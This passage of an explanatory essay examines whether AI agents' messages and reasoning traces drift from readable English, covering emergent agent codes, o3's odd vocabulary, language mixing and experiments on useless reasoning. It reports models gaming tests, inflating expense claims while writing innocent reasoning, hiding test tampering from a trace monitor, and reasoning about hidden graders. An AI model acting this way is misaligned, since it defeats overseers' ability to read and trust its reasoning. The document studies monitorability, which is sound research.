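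| Trained on the game, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 | 0.70 |
| Chooses among captions from an unchanged captioning model | 92% | 81% | −10.2 | −8.8 | 0.71 |

A speaker that learned the game from scratch, without any English, was 98% accurate with its listener but 50% accurate with people, no better than guessing.

The KL penalty kept the messages fluent, but people still understood the speaker trained with it less well than the plain captioning model, which had never been trained on the game. Replacing the learning listener with the fixed one raised people's success with the KL-penalized speaker from 69% to 75%. The remaining three-point gap with the captioning model may be due to chance, given 400 choices per speaker.

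### Why changed meanings are hard to notice

The speaker in the last row of the table could not lose its grammar, because a captioning model that never changed wrote 20 candidate captions and training affected only which one the speaker sent. Its use of words still shifted, and it sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". The captioning model occasionally writes false captions, and the speaker can learn to prefer one of them if the listener responds to it correctly.

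Checking the text alone would hardly reveal this. The speaker's average log probability was −10.2, close to the captioning model's −8.6. The measure that takes the picture into account also changed little, probably because most words kept their meaning and the few that didn't had little effect on the average.

The problem doesn't show up in task success either, since people did slightly better with this speaker than with the plain captioning model. If only one of two pictures contains a tent, "the tent is in the tree" still leads a person to the right one, even though it gets the tent's location wrong.

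To notice semantic drift, an observer has to compare the message with the thing it describes. Lazaridou and colleagues could do this easily because they had the pictures, but it is much harder when an agent reports on something only it has seen.

Even this comparison can't detect pragmatic drift, because the message is true. The drift grew as the agents became freer to adapt to each other. When the speaker could learn only which human-written caption to send, people did better than the trained listener, 92% to 88%. Once the speaker could also change how it processed the pictures, the trained listener did slightly better than people, 92% to 90%. The gap widened when the listener could also change how it processed them.

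### Do large language models drift when they talk to each other?

There is little evidence on what happens when large language models train together. The recent experiments closest to the 2017 work mostly reward readability, train only the speaker or involve no training. *Optima* (2024) trained groups of language-model agents with a reward that combined task performance, low token use and readable messages, so its results cannot show what the messages would have become without the readability reward.

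*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a speaker to describe recurring pictures to a listener. When the reward covered only success, the speaker reused its earlier messages without shortening them. When the reward also penalized length, it dropped details that the listener no longer needed, such as "with triangle tail". The shorter messages still used ordinary words from earlier ones. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that messages got shorter only when length was penalized.

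Developers design other short formats themselves. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method that saves tokens and improves accuracy just by changing the structure of the agents' messages. A format that people chose in advance may be hard for outsiders to read, but it has not drifted, and its designers can explain it.

Models can also invent words or codes in response to a prompt. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a game with ten pictures, without further training. When GPT-4o could use only one word per picture, between 14% and 64% of its words were new, depending on the type of picture. A person could guess the meaning of some, such as "Surfdog", but not of others, such as "blorple". When allowed two words, it invented almost none. When the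 researchers asked GPT-4o to create a concise language for pictures of flags, it reached 89% accuracy with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary language of similar length. They also asked for codes that outsiders would find hard to interpret, and got them.

Without pressure to be brief, models seem to stay wordy. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), people shortened their descriptions of a picture by the second time they mentioned it, while GPT-5 agents hardly shortened theirs.

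Strong pressure can change this without any training. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents treated a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and act, and the other had the treatment instructions. The correct treatment for each symptom changed every round, so the agents could not memorize it. In the hardest version, they could exchange only 150 characters per round. Between rounds, some pairs could discuss what had gone wrong at any length.

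GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 moved away from English when they had both the tight limit and the discussions. Their messages had an average perplexity of about 1,700 under GPT-2, an older language model, compared with 320 when they had 2,000 characters and no discussions. One successful pair of Opus agents wrote "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" to mean a gentle tone at all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. A pair that failed every round wrote "Sustained gentle tone at all 6 faces 12s, start L, let fade." Under the tight limit, pairs without discussions generally failed, and pairs with discussions still failed more than half the time. Two weaker open models stayed close to English and never succeeded under that limit.

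Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to decode the successful messages. That seems right for someone who sees only one message, but the codes keep traces of English. In "TONE6lg12", the letters "l" and "g" apparently stand for "left" and "gentle". The agents also agreed on their conventions in the discussions, so a supervisor who could read those would probably understand most of the code.

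New agents could often learn a code without that key. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, although results varied widely between codes. Some asked about symbols they didn't understand, with messages such as "P7?". Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that had not developed its own code, could partly learn Sonnet 4.6's codes.

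The Facebook bots' language drifted in 2017 because training adjusted their parameters, whereas the *GlossoGen* agents developed their codes with fixed parameters, by discussing past rounds and rereading earlier messages. Schmidt Sciences, which funded the *GlossoGen* project, describes the findings as early results in its announcement, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026).

News reports still tend to treat unreadable messages as a sign of secrecy. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) covers an experiment in which eight models shared simulated worlds for 16 days. In some worlds, up to half of the messages were indecipherable. That figure does not prove the headline's claim that the agents meant to exclude people. In *GlossoGen*, agents had nobody to hide from and wrote unreadable messages because they had to be brief.

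Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, caused the reverse confusion when some posts appeared to ask for private channels away from human readers. Kahn points out that the agents were no longer learning and were probably imitating science fiction and ordinary social media posts. A researcher linked two of the three most widely shared screenshots to human accounts that were marketing messaging apps for AI, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

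## What happens to reasoning traces when only the answer is rewarded?

A model that reasons alone has no partner to write for, and outcome-based reinforcement learning does not score its reasoning trace. Since early 2025, developers and outside testers have reported oddities in these traces, including mixed languages, familiar words with private meanings, and strings of repeated words. Some of these oddities seem to come from later stages of training, when developers were scoring more than the answer.

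### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successor

R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the closest thing to a pure test. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company skipped that step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

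For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. A program rewarded correct answers and gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Training then compared each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right tags and four have the right answer. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in a response with a positive advantage more likely. If a correct response switches to Chinese halfway through, the switch becomes more likely too, whether or not it helped.

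DeepSeek also applied a KL penalty, but it was weak. Its weight was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero could move far from its starting point while staying close to its current reference.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But DeepSeek reported "poor readability" and said the model occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly those two. The training questions were also in English or Chinese.

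DeepSeek did not say how often R1-Zero mixed languages or how many traces were hard to read. The excerpt it printed, from an intermediate version of the model, is quite clear. The model works through an equation, then stops to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Some of DeepSeek's dissatisfaction was about style. It wanted users to find the reasoning engaging and preferred "I", but R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person.

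There is little outside evidence that R1-Zero's reasoning is hard to read. In *readability and language mixing issues*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called unakar wrote that many samples looked normal and asked for proof of the problem. Another user reported mixed languages, but nobody posted an example. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, repeats the complaints about readability in its summary of how DeepSeek trained the models, which draws on DeepSeek's own account.

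DeepSeek put considerable effort into making the traces of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, readable. It collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and discarded those with repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the rest in a conversational style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1 on these solutions before starting reinforcement learning, and added a reward for keeping to one language.

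An intermediate version of DeepSeek's R1 still produced output that was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks before using the rest for further training. It saw mixed languages again in the last round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid, human-sounding style mainly to its own engineering. R1's readable traces are therefore poor evidence that text stays readable when only the answer is rewarded.

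It is less clear how much this work achieved. The researcher Arun Jose scored traces for illegibility (higher means less legible), and R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 4.30, a small gap. However, people who have used R1 a lot say its traces are usually easy to read and doubt the score.

### Ordinary words with new meanings in o3

R1-Zero's mixed languages are easy to spot. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, found a less visible change in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in 2025. The study examined versions of o3 that outsiders normally never see, which OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training.

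Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the wording in five tests from earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one, the model runs a treatment plant and has to record readings above a permitted limit, so it may have a reason to falsify the log. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and may claim to have finished it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call *metagaming*.

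The model also rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in this stage, but used them more often later. A growing share of these uses referred to something outside the test's story, such as a supposed grading system. A reader who saw "watchers" in the treatment-plant test might think of the plant's inspectors when the model meant whoever was scoring its answers.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these words. Comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text works well for finding extreme outliers, such as "disclaim", but much less well for "scoreboard", a normal word that looks odd only when a reader works out what it refers to.

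The counts do not fully separate a change in a word's meaning from a change of topic. If more of a model's reasoning is about graders, it will use "watchers" for graders more often, even if the word's meaning has not changed. A change of topic is a less convincing explanation for "aggregator", which few people would choose as a name for a grader.

GPT-5's use of the word "Redwood" is a clearer case. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but named Redwood as the evaluator, which METR described as a mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that it may not be one, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with evaluation or AI safety. In their five tests, the name came up more often than "OpenAI". A reader who takes the word literally could therefore draw a false conclusion from a readable sentence.

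Most sentences in the published excerpts are clipped but understandable. One reads "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which presumably means someone can see the conversation. The model's overall reasoning is harder to interpret. In the treatment-plant test, it wrote about "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if they were the same thing, so it is unclear whether it believed it was in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say they could not tell from the traces why the model took its misaligned actions.

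These findings come from one part of one training run. The researchers chose the five tests for technical convenience. All five put the model under some pressure to deceive or act selfishly, which gives it more reason than usual to think about who is watching. OpenAI's newer models also reasoned more about grading as training progressed, but the counts for individual words cover only these five tests.

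### Where the repeated words came from

The best-known examples of strange reasoning from o3, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", look quite different. People often attribute such passages to rewarding only the answer.

In earlier work, Schoen and other colleagues compared o3's traces with ordinary web text and found that one of the odd words, "overshadow", was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces. The ratio was highest on a set of graduate-level science questions, so tests of deception were not the only cause.

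Schoen has since said that the heavy repetition seems to come almost entirely from the safety training that followed. In that stage, OpenAI fine-tuned o3 directly on reasoning traces, so it was no longer trained only on whether its answers were right. The versions saved before this stage did not repeat themselves at length, but their words had already shifted in meaning. Schoen compares their traces to hasty personal notes in a shorthand that has developed over time and that nobody else could easily read.

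If this is right, the most quoted gibberish is weak evidence about the effects of outcome-based training. The evidence is a comparison of traces from before and after safety training, and nobody has published an experiment that repeats safety training with and without the suspected cause. Some of the odd vocabulary also appeared before safety training. One excerpt that Schoen and Nitishinskaya took from late in capability training contains the stray phrase "(makes illusions)", so safety training may have increased the frequency of words the model was already using.

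o3's traces remained useful to an automated reader despite their strange wording. In April 2026, about a year after the model's release, OpenAI added tests of monitorability to o3's system card, which reports safety results. In these tests, GPT-5 Thinking read the traces and had to infer facts about o3's behaviour. Where there were results for both models, it did at least about as well with o3's traces as with those from o1, an earlier model. However, GPT-5 Thinking comes from the same developer and may interpret this vocabulary better than a person would.

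### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) contains the most precise public figures on language mixing in reasoning traces. For these, Apollo Research counted the reasoning tokens written in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Cyrillic.

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
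| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

That is a 34-fold increase over GPT-5, although more than 99% of the tokens were still in Latin script. Apollo says that the foreign words often made sense in context and replaced an English word. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so the average may combine sensible substitutions with passages that had already broken down.

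The system card does not give separate figures for these two situations. It also doesn't specify whether the three models worked on the same tasks, and different tasks could substantially affect shares this small. The measure also misses words from foreign languages written in Latin script, such as Spanish.

Foreign words in a reasoning trace are not necessarily a step towards a private language. Some Chinese phrases in the traces of open models contain the wrong character for the right sound, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. Models do not type, so they probably learned it from human writing.

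### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, the main concern about OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was how little it wrote in its reasoning traces. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces reveal less about its behaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference comes from shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed, but it persisted in two sets of tests.

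One passage does concern wording, in some programming tests where a model can succeed only by getting around a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way of organising code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording in these cases "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible". The sentences may be clear, but they make the workaround sound more acceptable than it is.

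One of the two sets where the gap persisted consisted of health questions. OpenAI changed some of the prompts to see whether the answers would change. Astra's answers shifted, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. OpenAI counts this as a loss of both faithfulness and legibility, though it is mainly a loss of faithfulness under the definitions Emmons and colleagues use.

OpenAI also looked for hidden reasoning, in which a model conceals its real working inside ordinary text about something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of it in Astra.

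The system card includes a few traces from all three recent models, but the models had been told to alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning about a physics problem. GPT-5.5 began "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", which is ungrammatical but clear. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose, apparently because symbols have no capitals. We can't infer much from either example about how these models reason without such an instruction.

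### How much do developers differ?

Several people who have read many traces regard o3 as an outlier. They describe the reasoning of Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude and Chinese models such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM as much closer to normal English, even where the model is more capable than o3. One of them also found o3's reasoning before safety training less legible than R1-Zero's.

On logic puzzles, DeepSeek's V3.2 starts reasoning in nearly complete sentences but later drops verbs and spaces and uses an occasional Chinese word, despite a reward for consistent language. The text is unpolished, but a patient reader can still follow it.

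The difference between developers seems real, but it does not show what outcome-based training does on its own, because most developers also trained on the traces in some way or have not said whether they did.

| Models | What readers report | What is known about training on traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Usually readable | Learned from rewritten traces and earned a reward for consistent language |
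| OpenAI's o3, as released | Odd words and long repetitions | Safety training included fine-tuning on traces |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Short traces, sometimes empty | OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not grade traces directly to any significant extent |
| Anthropic's Claude | Ordinary English | Direct training on traces before Claude 4.5; later models first learned from older models' traces |
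| Google's Gemini | Ordinary English | Outside researchers do not know |

Anthropic's case is more complicated than the table shows because, for several recent models, the answer grader also accidentally received the reasoning in some training episodes. The grader had no instructions about what to do with it, so nobody outside the company can say how much this affected the style of the reasoning.

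Schoen argues that words drift in meaning by default, so a readable trace should make people suspect hidden training on the text. Schoen is also suspicious of the newer GPT-5 models because they write more like ordinary assistants. Critics reply that anyone could use this argument to dismiss any readable model as the result of hidden training. They also point out that direct training on o3's traces seems to have made them worse, so we can't assume that such training makes text readable. They think it more likely that most models start reinforcement learning with a clear style and keep it because nothing in the training pushes them to change.

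The critics are right that undisclosed training is not evidence of drift, but without knowing how Gemini and Grok were trained, they can't cite those models as evidence that drift is rare. R1-Zero remains the best-documented large model trained without a supervised start. DeepSeek reported problems with it but did not publish how often they occurred.

Better access to raw traces would help. OpenAI gives users summaries of the reasoning, so outsiders mostly depend on excerpts that the company or its testers select. Even the testers' access is limited. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra but could see its reasoning on only two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

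Selective quotation is a smaller problem for o3 than for most models, because Schoen and colleagues published word frequencies and full transcripts. In their earlier paper, they also almost always printed randomly chosen examples next to the striking ones. These data show that the strange words were common in o3, but not how common they are in other models.

Models also inherit style from one another. R1 learned from R1-Zero's corrected traces, and DeepSeek then trained several smaller models on R1's training data. Newer Claude models learned from older ones. Some researchers suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's traces, which would explain why the word "illusions" turns up in both, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If GPT-5 was trained this way, its odd words would be copied from o3 rather than a second case of the same drift.

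## Does strange reasoning text help the model, or is it a by-product of training?

People who have read o3's traces disagree about whether its odd words help the model. If a model needs strange text to reach its answers, making it write plainly will reduce its accuracy. If the text is useless, writing plainly won't reduce accuracy, and if the text comes from a fault, fixing the fault should improve the answers too.

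### Three hypotheses

The *efficient code* hypothesis is that the model has found wording that suits its reasoning better than ordinary English does.

The *harmless leftover* hypothesis is that odd text happened to appear in responses that earned a reward, and training reinforced it along with the useful reasoning around it. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and then always wears them.

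The *fault* hypothesis is that something in the training or the software garbles the text, and the answers suffer.

| Test | Efficient code | Harmless leftover | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the odd text | Accuracy falls a lot | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Paraphrase it in plain English | Accuracy falls, or the trace gets longer | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
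| Hold the model to one language | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Give the trace to another model | Only a reader that knows the code can use the odd parts | The reader does as well without the odd parts | The reader does worse with garbled traces |

If deleting strange text from a model's reasoning lowers its accuracy, the result is hard to interpret, because the model then has to continue from reasoning it would never have written. Arun Jose, who measured illegibility in several models, raised this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post. Jose also suspects that odd tokens can help without meaning anything, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another step of computation. 1a3orn suggests that filler might help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought. In both cases, deleting the text would lower accuracy even though the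 text had no hidden meaning.

There is little direct evidence on whether the odd words in OpenAI models' reasoning help the models. One critic of the efficient code idea put some of these words into prompts and found that the models seemed confused. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote two studies of o3's traces, objects that models may treat their own reasoning differently from text in a prompt. Schoen also cites work by Jose in which paraphrasing illegible passages sometimes restored performance, which suggests that at least some of those passages had a meaning that plain words could express.

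### Does the answer depend on the reasoning at all?

A trace can be useless even if every word in it is ordinary. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to check for this.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) tests whether the model needs its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If the trace has T tokens, pₖ is the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after the first k of them, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. Then

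CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the trace, its CIR is 0. If it instead gives that answer a probability of 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, JS is about 0.37 in the first half (with natural logarithms) and 0 in the second, so the CIR is about 0.18.

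*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) tests whether the trace is complete enough for another model to use without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A trace that reads "mirror the matrix, then crop it" would normally fail, because a reader can't carry out those steps without seeing the matrix. The measure is lenient because a trace can pass even if it leaves out some steps or the matching answers are wrong.

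Yu and colleagues used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before it started to reason. In a matrix puzzle, for example, accuracy rose while the model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

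The researchers then trained the model again without letting it reason. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was on average about 5 points less accurate than the version that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

This supports the leftover hypothesis for small models on puzzles they can solve directly. It is weaker evidence about odd wording, because the useless traces were vague, not garbled. Some evidence from larger models is similar. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

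Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn a way of reasoning and not the solutions. Without this step, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, and with 512 examples SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The vague reasoning had therefore been holding the model back, but o3-mini's examples also showed it how to solve the puzzles, so clearer writing may not explain all of the improvement.

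The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness + α × SR, or reward = correctness + β × CIR

With α or β set to 1, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other. A model could raise its SR score just by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also tried a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question, and that score rose too. The extra rewards did not reliably help with tasks the model could hardly solve before training, because these rewards contain no information about how to solve a task.

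### Vestigial reasoning

Some researchers call useless reasoning *vestigial*, after body parts that have lost their function. They argue that a model may need its trace early in training and later learn to find the answer without it. The model then keeps writing the trace because the reward doesn't discourage it.

In one experiment, a model earned rewards for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a secret rule, such as approving applicants of a certain nationality. After training, it made similar decisions when it had to answer without writing any reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly. Another model filed expense claims and earned more reward for larger claims, but lost reward if its reasoning mentioned a plan to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent reasoning, and it still inflated them when the researcher deleted that reasoning.

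Another example comes from an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming problems by tampering with the tests. When the model was rewarded only for the result, it planned this openly and briefly. When the researchers also penalized it for mentioning such plans, it wrote a very long trace that seemed to be an honest attempt at the problem, with only a slight hint of cheating at the end. This length is hard to explain if the model writes only what it needs. Long traces may have been common among rewarded responses.

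The usual reply is that these examples are special cases. In the expense and programming experiments, the reward depended on the trace as well as the outcome. Some models, including R1, were also trained with no incentive to be brief, and a length penalty should remove tokens that do nothing. Supporters of the vestigial view mostly accept this, but they worry that a model under such a penalty might write nothing on a task as simple as the loan decisions, or might learn to compress its reasoning into fewer tokens in ways people can't follow.

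However, a length penalty doesn't always make wording efficient. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with one, yet in long logic puzzles the model shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", even though each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but would have taken 89 with the words written out. V3.2 is probably imitating the way people abbreviate their notes, since a code designed to save tokens would use the full words here.

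### Holding a bilingual model to one language

Language mixing is easier to test than odd vocabulary because a program can block one language while the model writes. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that works in Chinese and English. On 500 mathematics problems, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of those to English prompts.

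When Li and colleagues prevented the model from writing English words in response to the Chinese prompts, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on such questions mostly in Chinese and switched to English out of a habit that usually helps.

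They then trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a switch would help at a given point. Blocking harmful switches and forcing helpful ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 points on the exam questions. The gains were modest and varied considerably between runs.

Some of the language switches look efficient. "Undefined" takes one token, while two possible Chinese translations take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Others look less useful, since the model sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck and often still failed to solve the problem. Even the useful switches are little evidence of a private code, because the English words kept their normal meaning and any bilingual reader could follow them.

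The test may also overstate the benefit of mixing. Li and colleagues note that blocking tokens might itself harm performance, since the model never learned to work under that restriction. They also cite a study of a smaller model on logic puzzles that found language mixing harmful. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the mix of languages in a trace reflects the mix in the model's internal representations. The switches are therefore probably not random, but this doesn't establish whether they help.

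Li and colleagues also counted language switches in DeepSeek's models. R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of Chinese prompts and R1 on 27.1%, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep to one language. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues always had the models choose the most likely next token, which reduces unusual output and so can change how often a model mixes languages.

### Training models on wrong or scrambled reasoning

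Researchers can also make the reasoning meaningless and measure how much accuracy a model loses. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and a correct path. For some models, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze.

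On mazes without loops, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, those trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped records solved 83.3%. On mazes with randomly placed walls, models trained on swapped records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct records. The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

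Valmeekam and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct paths, which sometimes made the written search less accurate. On the mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on artificial arithmetic word problems, where a program can check each step. They also scrambled the tokens in the first part of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

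| Reasoning in the training examples | All problems up to 15 operations | Problems with 15 operations | Problems with 20 operations, beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
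| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Models trained on partly scrambled reasoning learned to write a jumbled block followed by orderly steps, and they sometimes did far better than models without reasoning. But the jumbled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest was intact, so the result does not show that gibberish itself is useful. Models trained on fully scrambled reasoning did worse than those without any. Swapped reasoning did not help either. The model trained on it solved 82% of the problems in the training range, a result Puduppully and colleagues emphasize, but the model without reasoning solved 88%.

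In the mazes, by contrast, swapped text helped a great deal. Perhaps extra tokens of any kind gave the maze models more room to compute, while the arithmetic problems required specific intermediate results. Neither study tests this, but Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.

The most readable reasoning is not always the most useful, even when none of it is deliberately wrong. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment in which the traces that people found hardest to interpret helped a model most, while the traces they found easiest did not make it as accurate.

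The experiments show that reasoning can improve answers without being valid or readable. But all of these models learned from text that researchers chose, so the experiments don't show that the odd wording that emerges during reinforcement learning also improves answers.

### When the gibberish came from a faulty setup

The best evidence for the fault hypothesis concerns Jose's disputed illegibility score for R1. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a LessWrong post by nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment with Jose's code but had a different company run the model. In both experiments, R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the traces.

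| Measure | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.) The new host did better mainly on the questions that produced the most garbled traces. On those, the original host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the new host's 48%. The original host had probably set up the model incorrectly, which damaged both the model's reasoning text and its answers.

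Jose called the result convincing and agreed that it undermines some of the original paper's conclusions. R1-Zero's score comes from the same paper, so it needs the same check. Legibility also depends on sampling settings, not only on the host. nostalgebraist quotes an earlier remark by Jose that illegible traces are less common at a low temperature, which makes a model choose likely tokens more often.

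Jose still doubts that the garbled text was useless, since gibberish could be worse than clear reasoning and still better than no reasoning. Jose had found little overall relationship between legibility and correctness in a larger sample of 100 responses to each of 100 questions, although clearer traces did better on some questions and worse on others. Nostalgebraist agreed in reply that the new experiment does not test whether R1 would have done better by stopping when its reasoning became illegible.

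### Is drift the default?

After the correction to R1's score, o3 remained the main example in the 2026 dispute over Schoen's claim that drift is the default under outcome-based training. Schoen predicts that words will change their meaning unless developers prevent it, but does not predict a new language or long repetitions. Schoen thinks the changes in meaning are enough to make misbehaviour harder to spot in a trace.

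In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Schoen cited evidence from outside OpenAI, a report by Meta on its coding model CWM. Meta found that gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later when some gibberish responses succeeded and training reinforced them. This shows that outcome rewards can produce strange text in an unrelated model. It also suggests that the text hurts performance at first, which fits the leftover and fault hypotheses better than the hypothesis that the text is an efficient code.

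The critics blame o3's strange wording on a poor training setup and expect better training to make reasoning clearer and shorter. They point out that Claude's reasoning already seems to be both. If strange text is less efficient than English, companies also have a financial reason to get rid of it. 1a3orn adds that English already has many words with slightly different meanings, so a model would gain little from building a private code on top of them.

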